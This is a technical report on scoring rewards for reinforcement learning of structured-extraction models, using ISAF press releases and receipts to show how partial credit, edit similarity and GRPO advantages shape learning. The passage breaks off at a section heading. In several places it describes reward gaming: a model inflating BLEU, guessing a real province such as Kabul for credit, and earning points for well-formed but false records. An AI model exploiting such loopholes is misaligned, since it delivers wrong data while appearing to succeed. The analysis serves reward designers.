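# Partial credit in rewards for structured extraction, and what credit for nearly-right answers teaches

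## Extraction tasks, scores and training by reward

Structured extraction turns a document into a record with named fields. An invoice becomes a vendor, a date and a total, and a news report becomes an event, a place and a number of people. Computational linguists call the task information extraction. The encyclopedia entry *Information Extraction, Automatic* (Cunningham, 2006) defines it as taking text as input and producing "fixed-format, unambiguous data" as output. A language model can do this from a written instruction, and a developer who wants better records can train the model further, for example with reinforcement learning. In this method, the model produces records, a program scores each one, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring records become more likely.

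Whoever writes the scoring program has to decide how much credit to give a partly right record. A record with the right place but the wrong number of dead could earn nothing or more than half marks. A misspelled province could count as wrong or as nearly right. Since training moves the model towards whatever scores well, these choices affect what it learns, sometimes in ways the designer didn't intend.

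### A press release and its record

Between December 2009 and February 2013 the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, issued thousands of press releases about its operations. Alex Strick van Linschoten, who studied the war and now builds extraction software, copied them, split them into single incidents and labelled all 4,822 by hand, as he describes in *Publishing the ISAF Press Releases dataset* (2024). In June 2026 he used five of these labels as the example in a series of blog posts on reinforcement learning: province, event type, target group, minimum number killed and minimum number captured.

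The posts are a practitioner's notes, which offer a clear example but report no results. He introduced the series in *Off the frontier API* (2026) as a record of what he was learning, written mostly for himself. The scoring code discussed below dates from his first day of hands-on work, before he had trained any model with it.

*My first RL environment* (Strick van Linschoten, 2026) includes a sample task for this code, in which the model extracts a record from a single line of text: "detained 3 Taliban in Kandahar, no casualties". The reference answer, or gold record, gives the province as Kandahar, the event as a detention, the group as Taliban, the number killed as 0 and the number captured as 3. The model has to write its record in JSON, a plain-text format that pairs each field name with a value so that a program can read it.

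A gold record is somebody's interpretation of a document, and the two "minimum" fields show how much judgement that can involve. Strick van Linschoten estimated the numbers killed or detained using a fixed list of interpretations for certain terms in the releases. When a release uses a vague word for a group of detainees, the gold number depends on the list as well as the text, so a model that has never seen the list may get the number wrong even if it reads the release correctly.

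The code compares each field with the gold value by exact match, scoring 1 if the two are equal and 0 otherwise. It first removes stray spaces and ignores capitals, so "Kandahar" matches "kandahar", but "Kandahar province" does not. The word "three" does not match the figure 3. The record's score is the share of its five fields that match. The table shows three outputs, each for a different release, with the gold values from *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* (2026).

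| Model's output | Gold record | Fields matched | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kandahar, detention, Taliban, 0 killed, 3 captured | Kandahar, detention, Taliban, 0 killed, 3 captured | 5 of 5 | 1.0 |
| Helmand, airstrike, Haqqani, 1 killed, 0 captured | Helmand, airstrike, Taliban, 2 killed, 0 captured | 3 of 5 | 0.6 |
| A sentence guessing at a detention near Kabul | Kabul, detention, Taliban, 0 killed, 2 captured | none: not a record | 0 |

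The Helmand record names the wrong armed group and reports one death where the gold has two. A researcher counting deaths would take a false figure from it, yet it scores 0.6 because all five fields have equal weight, so the zero for captured counts as much as the number killed. The sentence about Kabul scores 0, even though a human reader could recover the right province and event from it, because the code requires valid JSON before it checks any field. Such a condition is called a gate, and an output that fails it scores 0 whatever else it contains.

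Many extraction rewards use F1 instead of the share of fields matched. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P), the share of the model's output that is right, and recall (R), the share of the gold that the model found. It equals 2PR/(P + R) and is low if either P or R is low. For the Helmand record, the model gave five values, the gold has five, and three agree, so precision, recall, F1 and the share of fields matched are all 0.6. If the model had left its two wrong values, the group and the number killed, blank, precision would have risen to 3 out of 3 and recall would have stayed at 3 out of 5. F1 would then have been 0.75, while the share of fields matched would still have been 0.6. F1, unlike the share of fields matched, therefore gives a model more credit for leaving a field blank than for filling it in wrongly.

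### Three things that go by the name of partial credit

Partial credit is any reward above zero for an output that is not fully correct. The term covers three practices with different risks.

Credit for valid form rewards the model for output that a program can read, whatever values it contains. Strick van Linschoten sketched a scorer of this sort for invoices in *Off the frontier API*. It uses no gold record and averages four checks: whether the output parses, has the required fields, has totals that add up, and takes every word from the document. An output with an invented vendor and sums that do not add up would pass only the first two and score 0.5. His press-release scorer, by contrast, gives no credit for form and uses it only as a gate. *EAGER* (2026), a method for training models to extract events, likewise filters out malformed outputs before it scores any extraction.

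The Helmand record received credit across fields. Each field is plainly right or wrong, and the record earns partial credit for the correct ones. The reward is for true information, although the record also contains false information.

Near-miss credit applies within a single field, when the value differs from the gold value but resembles it. A common measure of resemblance is edit similarity, which divides the number of single-character edits separating two strings by the length of the longer string and subtracts the result from one. If a model drops a letter and writes "kandhar" for "kandahar", the similarity is 0.88. Afghanistan also has provinces called Paktia and Paktika, whose names differ by one letter, so a model that confuses them gets a similarity of 0.86. The two scores are almost equal, although the first error is a misspelling and the second could place a raid in the wrong province.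 Near-miss credit is the most doubtful of the three because it can give credit for a value that is simply false.

A reward can include some of these kinds of credit and leave out others. *GUI-Libra* (2026), which trains models to operate graphical interfaces, gives a weight of 0.1 to valid form. It also gives full marks for a typed value if the word-level F1 between that value and the demonstrated one exceeds 0.5. But it multiplies the value check by a check on the type of action, so a right value attached to the wrong action gets nothing for accuracy. This reward therefore gives form credit and near-miss credit but no credit across fields, while the press-release scorer gives only credit across fields. When an experiment finds that "partial credit" helped, the first question is which kind the reward gave.

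### From labelled answers to rewards

The older way to train a model on the 4,822 labelled incidents is supervised fine-tuning, which shows the model a release and its gold record and raises the probability of that record token by token (tokens are the word fragments in which a model reads and writes). In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own records during training, and the gold record is used only to score them. *The Five Stages of Reinforcement Learning* (Strick van Linschoten, 2026) likewise distinguishes fine-tuning examples, which supply an answer to copy, from reinforcement-learning tasks, which supply a way to score an attempt.

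He also worked through two methods that stop short of full reinforcement learning. The first fine-tunes only on the model's records that score 1.0, as if they were labels, which discards the Helmand record. The second keeps every record and weights it by its score. The Helmand record then counts at 0.6 strength, and the model learns to imitate all of it, including the wrong group and wrong death count, only more weakly. Unlike full reinforcement learning, neither method can push the model away from a bad output. The sentence about Kabul has a weight of zero under the simple weighting and drops out, but under a softmax weighting, which turns the scores into positive shares that sum to one, it even keeps a share of about 0.13 among his four sample records.

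The method he describes is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for training models on mathematics. For each task the model makes several attempts, called rollouts; Shao and colleagues sampled 64 per question. The scorer gives each rollout a reward, and GRPO converts the rewards into advantages by comparing the rollouts with each other. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

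$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread. A positive advantage makes the output more probable on similar tasks, and a negative one makes it less probable. An advantage further from zero changes the probability more, but GRPO limits the change by capping how much a single update can gain from changing a token's probability and by penalising drift from a reference model.

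Suppose that four rollouts for the Helmand release score 1.0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0, and that both of the 0.6 records contain the errors in the table. The average is 0.55 and the standard deviation about 0.36, so the advantages are 1.26, 0.14, 0.14 and −1.54. The faulty records lie just above the average, and the update makes them slightly more likely. Under a binary reward, which pays 1 for a fully correct record and nothing for anything else, the same four rollouts score 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their advantages are 1.73 for the correct record and −0.58 for each of the others, and the faulty records become less likely. (Conventions differ here. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026) divides by the group size when it computes the standard deviation, which gives the figures above; *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) divides by one less, which would turn 1.73 into 1.5.)

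In this form of GRPO, Shao and colleagues assign the same advantage to every token in an output, so "Haqqani" gets the same small push upwards as "Helmand". The fully correct rollout in the group gives "Taliban" a much larger push, which over many updates should make it more likely than "Haqqani". This can only happen if the model samples a fully correct rollout.

### What each kind of reward costs

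A harder release might produce no correct record in four attempts. Suppose three rollouts contain the same two errors and the fourth is prose. A graded reward, which can take values between zero and full credit, might give the three faulty records 0.6 each and the prose 0. Each faulty record then has an advantage of 0.58, and the group contains no better record to offset it. The model learns to write valid JSON and to get three fields right, but it also learns the two errors. A binary reward gives all four rollouts 0, so there are no advantages and the model learns nothing from the release. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) describes an example of this in which all eight rollouts on a hard question are wrong and contribute nothing to the update.

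How often this happens in training depends on the model and the task. *SEVA* (2026), which trains a model to check factual claims and report its verdict as structured output, attributes a collapse in the training signal to binary reward. It reports that 28 per cent of the starting model's outputs were not valid JSON, about 35 per cent of the valid ones had the wrong label, and five to seven of the eight rollouts in a typical group scored zero. The two failure rates together imply closer to four zeros per group, and even a group with seven zeros and one success still provides a training signal. At a uniform failure rate of 53 per cent, fewer than one group in a hundred would fail completely. The problem is serious where failures are concentrated on particular hard documents, or where a fully correct answer requires many fields to be right at once.

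Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, observed both drawbacks in one small experiment. They trained language models to produce a particular film quotation, which made success easy to measure. Before training, one model, Qwen3-1.7B, produced the quotation in 0.48 per cent of samples. A reward for the exact string alone raised this to 10 per cent, while a reward based on edit distance raised it to nearly 50. They then repeated the experiment with a version of the model already fine-tuned on the quotation, which began at 14 per cent. The exact-string reward raised this to 98.7 per cent, and this time the edit-distance reward did worse. Clay and colleagues think this is probably because edit distance gives too little extra reward for the exact string over a close approximation. The figures do not carry over to extraction,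 where the right values change with every document rather than forming one memorised sentence. But extraction may show the same pattern, in which rewarding resemblance helps a model that almost never succeeds and holds back one that often does.

They call the edit-distance reward "dense" and the exact-string reward "sparse". Strick van Linschoten uses "sparse" for any score computed once on the finished answer, however many parts it has, so both rewards are sparse by his definition. Calling the exact-string reward "binary" and the edit-distance reward "graded" avoids this confusion.

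The question is when the signal from a graded reward justifies giving credit to wrong answers. Published reward designs are a natural place to begin because they record what builders chose to reward and by how much, but publication does not show that a design works. Theory can establish which answer has the highest expected credit under a given rule when the model is unsure, and what GRPO does with the resulting scores. Finding out whether a real model learns to give that answer requires experiments in which two training runs differ only in their reward. Many of these experiments come from neighbouring tasks, such as calling software tools or writing database queries, and they deserve more weight the closer the output is to a record with fields. All of this assumes that the gold record is correct. Strick van Linschoten's own labels sometimes spell Paktia as "paktya", so a model with the right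 spelling loses a point, and only audits of reference data can show how common such cases are. Reports from systems in use add behaviour that nobody thought to test for, but several things usually change at once, so it is hard to tell whether the reward caused the behaviour.

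## Published designs: how a whole record is scored

Results published with a reward function are hard to attribute to the reward, because a trained model also depends on its data, starting point, learning algorithm and any fine-tuning before or after. Few design papers include a second run that differs only in the reward.

*Stockmark-Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni-JapanDocReader* (Chen, Aida and colleagues, 2026) compared two training algorithms using the same reward. The model turns an image of a Japanese page into a JSON list of the page's elements, such as headings, tables and formulas, with the position and contents of each. The algorithms were DAPO and GSPO, two relatives of GRPO that measure and limit updates differently. The model scored 86.60 out of 100 on a parsing benchmark before this training, 87.67 after DAPO and 84.01 after GSPO. Judged from one run alone, the reward could seem to work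 or to fail, depending on the algorithm.

In most extraction rewards, the scorer parses the output, pairs its fields and list items with those in the gold record, scores each pair and combines the scores. Some scorers also deduct credit for values that are not in the gold record.

### Parsing and the gate

Like the press-release scorer, many of these rewards have a gate, but the requirements for passing it differ. Agarwal, Joshi and Rojkova (2025), in *Think Inside the JSON*, trained a small model called ThinkJSON to fill in JSON templates from text. Their reward is zero if the output has no marked answer or if the answer does not parse. Godoy (2025), in *Extract-0*, also gives zero to a record that lacks a required field, so a record with one omission can score the same as prose. Chen and colleagues also give zero to truncated and badly repetitive outputs, but they are more lenient with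 smaller faults. An element with an invalid type lowers a separate score for form and is left out of the later comparison, but the rest of the page still counts.

A gate that gives invalid outputs a score of zero can account for most of a reported improvement. Godoy tested Extract-0, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 synthetic extraction tasks, using the training reward as the measure. The average reward rose from 0.507 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.573 after reinforcement learning, while the share of outputs that were valid JSON rose from 79.9 to 89.0 per cent. Among valid outputs, the average rose only from about 0.635 to 0.644, so most of the gain came from more outputs passing the gate. The newly valid outputs may come from harder documents, which would hide some improvement in the extracted values. GPT-4.1 scored 0.457 on the same tasks, but the comparison favours Extract-0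 because it was trained on the measure.

A strict pass-or-fail check gives little guidance to a model that rarely passes it. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, ran into this problem with long, deeply nested schemas (a schema is a formal description of the fields a record must have). In their main task, the model can write any JSON text that satisfies a given schema, so there are no gold values and the only aim is valid form. They replaced the pass-or-fail check with the share of the output's tokens that are correct. If the text fails to parse, their program splits it at the error and checks what remains.

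Lu and colleagues compared the two checks in short training runs on a model with 3 billion parameters. The untrained model scored 28.51 per cent on their benchmark. It reached 31.15 per cent with the pass-or-fail check and 35.59 per cent with the finer check, so partial credit for form helped in a task where form was the goal. Having the model write comments about the structure as it generated the JSON, a change unrelated to partial credit, helped more, and the score reached 44.89 per cent.

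*GuirlVG* (2025), which trains models to locate items on a screen, provides weaker evidence for the same idea. It replaces an all-or-nothing check on tags with a fraction of a point for each tag, and average accuracy rises by 0.7 points from 79.2 per cent. The new version also removes the JSON requirement from the prompt and accepts coordinates in any style, so the gain may not come from the partial credit.

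### Adding or multiplying points for form

Hu and Wu (2025), in *RL-Struct*, use no gate. Their main task is to write recipes as JSON, and their reward adds up points for form and content:

$$R = 1.0\,R_{\text{valid}} + 1.0\,R_{\text{keys}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{content}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{length}}$$

The validity term is 1 if the output parses, and the keys term is 1 if all the required field names appear. The format term gives up to 0.8 for a code block labelled as JSON. The content term is the F1 between the output's contents and the reference, and the length term is −0.1 if the output is too short or too long. These formulas give a maximum of 2.9, although a caption in the paper gives 3.2.

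Content supplies only 0.5 of the 2.9 points. A well-formed recipe with entirely wrong contents earns 2.4, more than a recipe with perfect contents but a missing bracket, which does not parse and earns at most 1.9. This matters while the model still makes errors of form. Once every rollout in a group is well formed, they all earn the same 2.4 points for form. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which cancels those points and leaves only differences in content.

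Hu and Wu report that validity rose quickly in the first 100 of 250 training steps, while content accuracy rose more gradually afterwards. They call this an "emergent curriculum", in which the model learns form before content without a schedule. But form carried nearly five times as many points as content, and they say they chose the weights to put form first. Without a run that weights content more heavily, we can't tell whether the order comes from the weights or from form being easier to learn.

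They removed the points for form one component at a time. Without the validity term, the share of valid JSON fell from 92.1 to 68.3 per cent. Without the keys term, structural accuracy fell from 89.7 to 45.6 per cent. Content accuracy, which combines word overlap with a grade from GPT-4, was 84.5 per cent with the full reward and stayed between 83.0 and 85.0 in these runs. The points for form clearly improved form, but it is unknown whether the points for content improved content, because every run kept them.

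Multiplication avoids paying for form on its own. Nonesung, Nitarach and colleagues (2026), in *Typhoon OCR 2*, train small models to read Thai documents. They give zero to an output that reaches the length limit without finishing, and score any other output as

$$r = m \cdot \max(0.6,\; 1 - 0.1k)$$

Here m is the score for the task and k is the number of kinds of structural fault in the output, such as malformed tables or heavy repetition. A well-formed output with nothing right in it scores zero because m is zero. A fully correct output scores at least 0.6 however many faults it has. After training with this reward, the larger model got stuck in repetition on 0.7 per cent of pages, down from 3.2 per cent. These figures compare the model before and after the whole training stage, so the improvement could come from scoring unfinished outputs zero rather than from the multiplication.

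### Pairing fields and list items

Once a record parses, its values have to be matched with those in the reference record. In a flat record, the scorer can match them by field name. The ThinkJSON reward goes through every name that occurs in either record and counts a match when both records have that name with the same value. The algorithm, as Agarwal and colleagues write it, compares only top-level entries. Their templates put the sections of a document inside a nested list, so one wrong value anywhere in that list makes the whole entry wrong. For chart data, Nonesung and colleagues instead compute an F1 over matching values, so one wrong number lowers the score only by its own share.

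List items have no names to match them by, and comparing them by position can fail badly. Chen and colleagues point out that one extra element near the start of a page shifts all the later ones, so a nearly perfect output looks almost entirely wrong. Many designs therefore use bipartite matching, which pairs items by similarity and uses each item at most once.

Suppose that a press release reports two detentions in Kandahar with nobody killed. The gold list has one detention of 3 Taliban and one of 1 Haqqani fighter. The model also lists two incidents in Kandahar: a detention of 2 Taliban with nobody killed, and a raid on the Taliban with 1 killed and 3 captured. If similarity is the share of the five fields that agree, the possible pairs have these scores:

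| Model's item | Gold: 3 Taliban detained | Gold: 1 Haqqani fighter detained |
|---|---|---|
| Detention, Taliban, 0 killed, 2 captured | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Raid, Taliban, 1 killed, 3 captured | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The items can be paired in two ways. Pairing them in order gives 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0, and crossing them gives 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. Optimal matching uses the pairing with the highest total, so the model scores 1.2, even though this compares its first item with the gold incident it resembles less. Greedy matching takes the best single pair first, which is worth 0.8, and this leaves 0.2 for the other pair.

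Godoy uses optimal matching and turns the total into a score for the list:

$$\text{score}(P, G) = \frac{2\sum_{(i,j)\in M} s_{ij}}{|P| + |G|}$$

The sum runs over the matched pairs M, s is the similarity of a pair, and |P| and |G| are the numbers of items in the model's list and the gold list. This is F1 with similarities in place of exact matches. With the similarities from the table, the crossed pairing would score 2 × 1.2 / 4 = 0.6. Godoy computes similarity from sentence embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning, and ignores pairs with a similarity at or below 0.35. Padding a list lowers the score because every item the model writes increases the denominator. If the model writes the only gold item twice, the second copy is unmatched and the score is 2 × 1 / 3 = 0.67.

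The rule for pairing can be stricter than the rule for scoring, or separate from it. Chen and colleagues greedily match page elements of the same type by how much their positions overlap, without using the text. *ProUIE* (2026), a method for training models to extract entities, relations and events, matches each gold event to at most one predicted event of the same type. It chooses the pair that shares the most details, such as who did what to whom, then counts correct, invented and missing details, giving credit only for those that agree.

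In *From Recognition to Reasoning*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) allow some variation in wording but almost none in amounts when they match the purchases listed on a receipt. Two lines match only if a mixture of text similarities totals at least 0.75 and their amounts differ by no more than 0.05. A line with the right product but a price that is off by more than that earns nothing.

### Combining the scores

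The remaining choice is how to turn the separate scores into one number. Godoy takes a plain mean over the set F of fields that the schema asks for:

$$R = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F} \text{similarity}(\text{output}_f, \text{gold}_f)$$

A mean gives every field the same weight, however much the field contains. Wang and colleagues average over 19 fields per receipt, so the complete list of purchases counts for about 5 per cent, the same as the currency. After reinforcement learning, their 8-billion-parameter model improved from 0.7736 to 0.7950 in overall F1, but its score on the list fell from 0.6462 to 0.6373. The 4-billion-parameter model also improved overall, but its list score fell further, from 0.6478 to 0.6215. The list's small share of the reward may explain these declines, but without a run that gave the list more weight, other explanations remain possible. The 2-billion-parameter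 model collapsed during training and dropped from 0.6496 to 0.4466 overall, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its size.

Builders can instead set the weights by hand. Chen and colleagues multiply their gate V, which is 0 or 1, by a weighted sum:

$$R = V\,(0.45\,S_{\text{text}} + 0.20\,S_{\text{table}} + 0.15\,S_{\text{form}} + 0.10\,S_{\text{position}} + 0.05\,S_{\text{formula}} + 0.05\,S_{\text{picture}})$$

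Text and tables get credit for similarity to the gold, so a valid page can score almost anywhere between 0 and 1. The picture component gives credit only for putting some description in the right place, so a false description gets as much credit as a true one.

The weights were a poor guide to what improved. In the successful run, almost all of the gain came from formulas, which rose from 89.48 to 92.87 points even though their weight was only 0.05. Text, with nine times that weight, hardly changed, and tables got slightly worse. The run also made the model worse at answering questions about documents, which the reward did not measure, and its average score on them fell from 0.844 to 0.825.

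*Structured Document Translation via Format Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares rewards for translating documents with XML markup. Apart from a reward for exact structural match, the single reward that improved exact match the most was one for similarity between the markup trees. A reward for the text inside each part of the document gave the largest improvement in a learned measure of translation quality. A reward based on BLEU, a standard measure of text overlap, did not, although both measures are supposed to track the content. The model had partly learned to raise its BLEU score in particular.

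The ThinkJSON reward averages the share of matching entries with a comparison of length:

$$r = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{matching entries}}{|K_{\text{output}} \cup K_{\text{gold}}|} + \frac{\min(\ell_{\text{output}}, \ell_{\text{gold}})}{\max(\ell_{\text{output}}, \ell_{\text{gold}})}\right)$$

K stands for the set of names in a record and ℓ for its length. Agarwal and colleagues include length as a sign of completeness. They do not say whether length counts characters or entries, but either way a record of the right length with every value wrong earns 0.5. They also round the reward to one decimal place, so a record of the right length with one wrong entry out of eleven scores 1.0 instead of 0.955, the same as a perfect record.

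ThinkJSON matched 62.41 per cent of fields on a benchmark of about 6,500 examples, compared with 42.88 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 41.43 per cent for DeepSeek R1. Only 0.27 per cent of its output was superfluous or malformed. However, Agarwal and colleagues fine-tuned the model on labelled examples after the reinforcement learning and give these figures only for the finished model, so we cannot tell from them what the reward contributed or whether the length term helped.

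### Blank and invented fields

A record can contain every gold value and still be false if the model has added something. Whether the addition lowers the score depends on the denominator. Godoy divides by the number of fields in the schema, so an extra field outside the schema doesn't lower the score, although an extra item within a list does. The ThinkJSON reward divides by the number of field names that occur in either record, so an invented field lowers the score even when all the others match.

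The Stockmark reward divides by the number of gold elements, so adding a fourth paragraph to a page that has three usually doesn't lower the score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a penalty for later work. They do penalise an element of a kind that the page lacks, such as a table on a page of plain text. But the same rule gives full marks for each kind that is absent from both the page and the output, so an empty list for a page of plain text would pass the gate and score at least 0.30 for containing no tables, formulas or pictures.

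Wang and colleagues address invention directly. Receipts leave many fields legitimately blank, since a restaurant bill has no place of departure. Their reward for each field depends on whether the gold and the model's record have a value there:

| | Model gives a value | Model leaves the field blank |
|---|---|---|
| Gold has a value | similarity, from 0 to 1 | 0 |
| Gold is blank | −0.5 | 0.3 |

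If the gold field is blank, inventing a value scores 0.8 less than leaving it blank. Wang and colleagues kept the credit for a correct blank modest so that the model would not learn to leave everything empty. If the gold field has a value, a completely wrong answer scores 0, the same as a blank. So when a receipt clearly contains, say, an invoice number that the model cannot read, guessing does not lower its score. F1 is stricter in this case, as the Helmand record showed.

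They report that false positives fell by up to 68.9 per cent in complex fields. That is the effect of reinforcement learning with the whole reward, so it does not establish how much the penalty of 0.5 contributed.

### One record under three rewards

The first press release in this report, about three Taliban detained in Kandahar, shows how much scores differ between these designs. Suppose the model gets four of the five fields right but names the Haqqani network instead of the Taliban. The table gives the score of this record and four others under three of the rewards. The scores assume that every wrong value has no similarity to the gold value and that every output has the code block and length that the RL-Struct reward requires.

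| Output | ThinkJSON | Extract-0 | RL-Struct, as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five fields right | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Four right, wrong group | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.97 |
| All five right, plus an invented sixth | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.98 |
| All five wrong, same length as the gold | 0.5 | 0 | 0.83 |
| All five right, closing bracket missing | 0 | 0 | at most 0.66 |

A binary reward would give 1 to the top row and 0 to the rest. The graded rewards do not all rank the records in the same order. The ThinkJSON reward scores the record with the wrong group above the one with an invented field, while the other two score it below. Under RL-Struct, naming the wrong group lowers the reward by 3 per cent of the maximum, and getting every value wrong lowers it by only 17 per cent.

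The wrong group lowers the score most under Extract-0, but the real score would probably be higher than 0.8. Godoy compares names by their sentence embeddings, and "Haqqani" and "Taliban" are likely to earn some credit for similarity because both name Afghan armed groups.

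## Published designs: how a nearly right value is scored

The credit a wrong value receives depends on the rule for comparing it with the gold value. Builders use seven main rules, and each tolerates different errors. One of them, canonicalisation, converts accepted variants of a value to a standard form before comparing.

| Comparison | Errors it forgives | Errors it may also credit |
|---|---|---|
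| Exact match | none | none |
| Exact match after canonicalisation | listed variants, such as capitals or date formats | different values that the mapping merges |
| Edit similarity | misspellings and misread characters | a different name or number with similar characters |
| Token F1 | extra words, missing words, changed order | one wrong word among right ones |
| Embedding similarity | rewording | a different thing of the same kind |
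| Numeric tolerance | rounding | a wrong number within the margin |
| Judging model | whatever its instructions allow | whatever it misjudges |

### Exact match and edit similarity

Exact match is a common way to test extraction systems. *VAREX* (2026), a benchmark for extracting records from documents, uses it as the main measure after normalising the extracted and reference values. The drawback of exact match as a reward is that a nearly right value earns no more than a missing one. *POCA* (2026), which trains image generators to draw legible text, uses edit similarity for this reason. In *OCRia-1 Technical Report*, Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2026) likewise object that pass-or-fail tests of document transcription score a nearly correct table the same as a missing one.

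*Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a small document-reading model trained under one scoring rule and tested under another. Its extraction reward is the edit similarity of the field values, with zero for a missing field. The test of the finished model uses exact match after normalisation, and the model scores 59.09 per cent. Training therefore gave partial credit for values that are wrong under the test. The report compares training stages and methods, not rewards, so the effect of this mismatch is unknown.

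Edit similarity works well for misspellings and character recognition errors, since nobody would mistake "kandhar" for another province. It works less well when a small change turns one valid value into another.

### Paktia, Paktya and Paktika

"Paktya" is another spelling of Paktia, while Paktika is a different province. Each is one edit away from "Paktia", and the similarity measure divides the number of edits by the length of the longer string. "Paktya" therefore scores 1 − 1/6 = 0.83, and "Paktika", which has seven letters, scores 1 − 1/7 = 0.86, so the wrong province scores higher than the alternate spelling.

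No threshold on this measure can accept the first pair and reject the second. Any cut-off low enough to accept 0.83 also accepts 0.86, and a cut-off of 0.85 would accept the wrong province and reject the alternative spelling. Other Afghan provinces cause the same trouble:

| Strings compared | Same province? | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|
| dai kundi, daikundi | yes | 0.89 |
| paktika, paktia | no | 0.86 |
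| paktya, paktia | yes | 0.83 |
| nimroz, nimruz | yes | 0.83 |
| zabul, kabul | no | 0.80 |
| sar-e pul, sar-e-pol | yes | 0.78 |

Suppose a model writes Paktika where the gold answer is Paktia, and gets the other four fields right. The record scores (4 + 0.86)/5 = 0.97 with edit similarity and 0.80 with exact match. Edit similarity therefore lowers the score by only 0.03 for placing the raid in the wrong province, instead of 0.20. The record also scores very slightly more than one that spells the correct province "paktya".

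### Why a cut-off does not help

The best-known version of edit similarity has a cut-off. Biten, Tito and colleagues (2019), in *Scene Text Visual Question Answering*, introduced Average Normalized Levenshtein Similarity, or ANLS, to score answers to questions about text in photographs. If NL is the number of edits divided by the length of the longer string, an answer scores

$$s = \begin{cases} 1 - \mathrm{NL} & \text{if } \mathrm{NL} < 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if } \mathrm{NL} \ge 0.5 \end{cases}$$

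ANLS scores each answer against the closest accepted answer, then averages the scores over all questions. Biten and colleagues wanted a model to lose a little credit if it finds the right sign but misreads a few letters, and to get none if it picks the wrong sign. They reasoned that an answer at least half wrong must come from the wrong sign. *InfographicVQA* (2021), which adopts the measure for questions about infographics, likewise says such an answer is highly unlikely to be a reading error.

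The cut-off removes credit for chance overlaps. "Haqqani" has an edit similarity of 0.29 with "Taliban", which ANLS turns into 0. However, a small edit distance does not show that the model found the right answer. Two signs in a photograph rarely differ by one letter, but the names of some of Afghanistan's 34 provinces do, and ANLS still gives Paktika 0.86.

Raising the cut-off doesn't solve the problem either. *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses* (2026), an evaluation at the German central bank, counts a value as a match if it is more than 80 per cent similar to the gold value. Plain edit similarity would still accept both Paktya and Paktika at that level, although the bank's string measure also tolerates changes in word order and may score them differently.

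ANLS began as an evaluation metric, but developers soon used it in training. *Towards Escaping from Language Bias and OCR Error* (2022) adds a training term based on ANLS, and *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* uses ANLS as the reward for question answering. *ANLS* (2024) introduces an extended version, ANLS*, that can score whole records as well as single strings.

### An alias table

Strick van Linschoten's code in *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* requires the model's province to match the gold province exactly once both names are standardized, and it doesn't measure how similar they are. It lowercases both names, removes stray spaces, and uses a short table to replace aliases with standard names. The table turns "paktya" into "paktia" and handles the variants of Nimruz, Daikundi and Sar-e-Pol listed above. "Paktika" is not an alias, so it stays unchanged and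 doesn't match "paktia".

For a record whose other four fields are right and whose gold province is Paktia, the three methods give these scores:

| Comparison for the province | Model writes "paktya" | Model writes "paktika" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Edit similarity or ANLS | 0.967 | 0.971 |
| Alias table, then exact match | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The table also fixes the opposite case, where the model writes "paktia" and the gold record has "paktya". The spelling "paktya" appears in 197 of the 4,822 gold records.

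However, someone has to find the variants and add them to the table. "Paktiya" is not in it, so it would score zero. The method also works only for fields with a limited set of values, which rules out most names of people and free descriptions. A scorer can instead store several accepted answers with each gold value. *InfoMem* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about long texts, gives full reward for matching any answer on such a list and nothing otherwise.

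Canonicalisation can create errors when it removes too much. *InfoMem* deletes dollar signs, percentage signs and degree marks when it normalises answers, so "$5" and "5%" both become "5". This may be harmless in the paper's own task, but in a loan agreement it would give full credit to an answer that confused a $5 fee with a 5% interest rate.

### Checking that a province exists

A second function in the press-release code returns 1 if the province is on a list of the 34 real ones and 0 otherwise. Strick van Linschoten took the list from outside the dataset because the gold column contains misspellings, regions such as "southern afghanistan" and cells with several values. He argues that a reward needs both functions, since without the second it might favour plausible provinces that do not exist.

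An exact match with a valid gold value already excludes invented provinces, so adding credit for existence only raises the score of wrong answers that name a real place. If the field's score were the average of the two checks, Paktika would earn 0.5 where the gold is Paktia, and so would Kabul or Herat. A model could write "Kabul" for every release and never score less than 0.5 on this field. When a release gives no clue to the province, a guess would score higher than a blank.

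Replacing the credit for real provinces with a penalty for made-up ones makes no difference under GRPO if the penalty also applies to blanks. Every score then falls by the same amount, so the advantages don't change. If the penalty doesn't apply to blanks, a wrong but real province scores the same as a blank, and there is little reason left to guess without evidence.

The existence check is safer as a condition for earning match credit. It then has no effect when the gold value is valid, but when the gold value is an invalid one such as "southern afghanistan", every rollout scores zero on the field, so copying the bad label brings no advantage. A builder can also run the check on the gold records before training and correct the ones that fail.

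Rangapur and colleagues reached a similar principle by testing each part of their reward on constructed answers before training. They found that a check on counts or labels must also require correct placement, because otherwise an answer with every element in the wrong place scores well. In another test, an empty answer received a quarter of the total because some parts of the reward returned a middle score when they had nothing to compare, so the researchers changed that score to zero.

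### Words, meanings and judges

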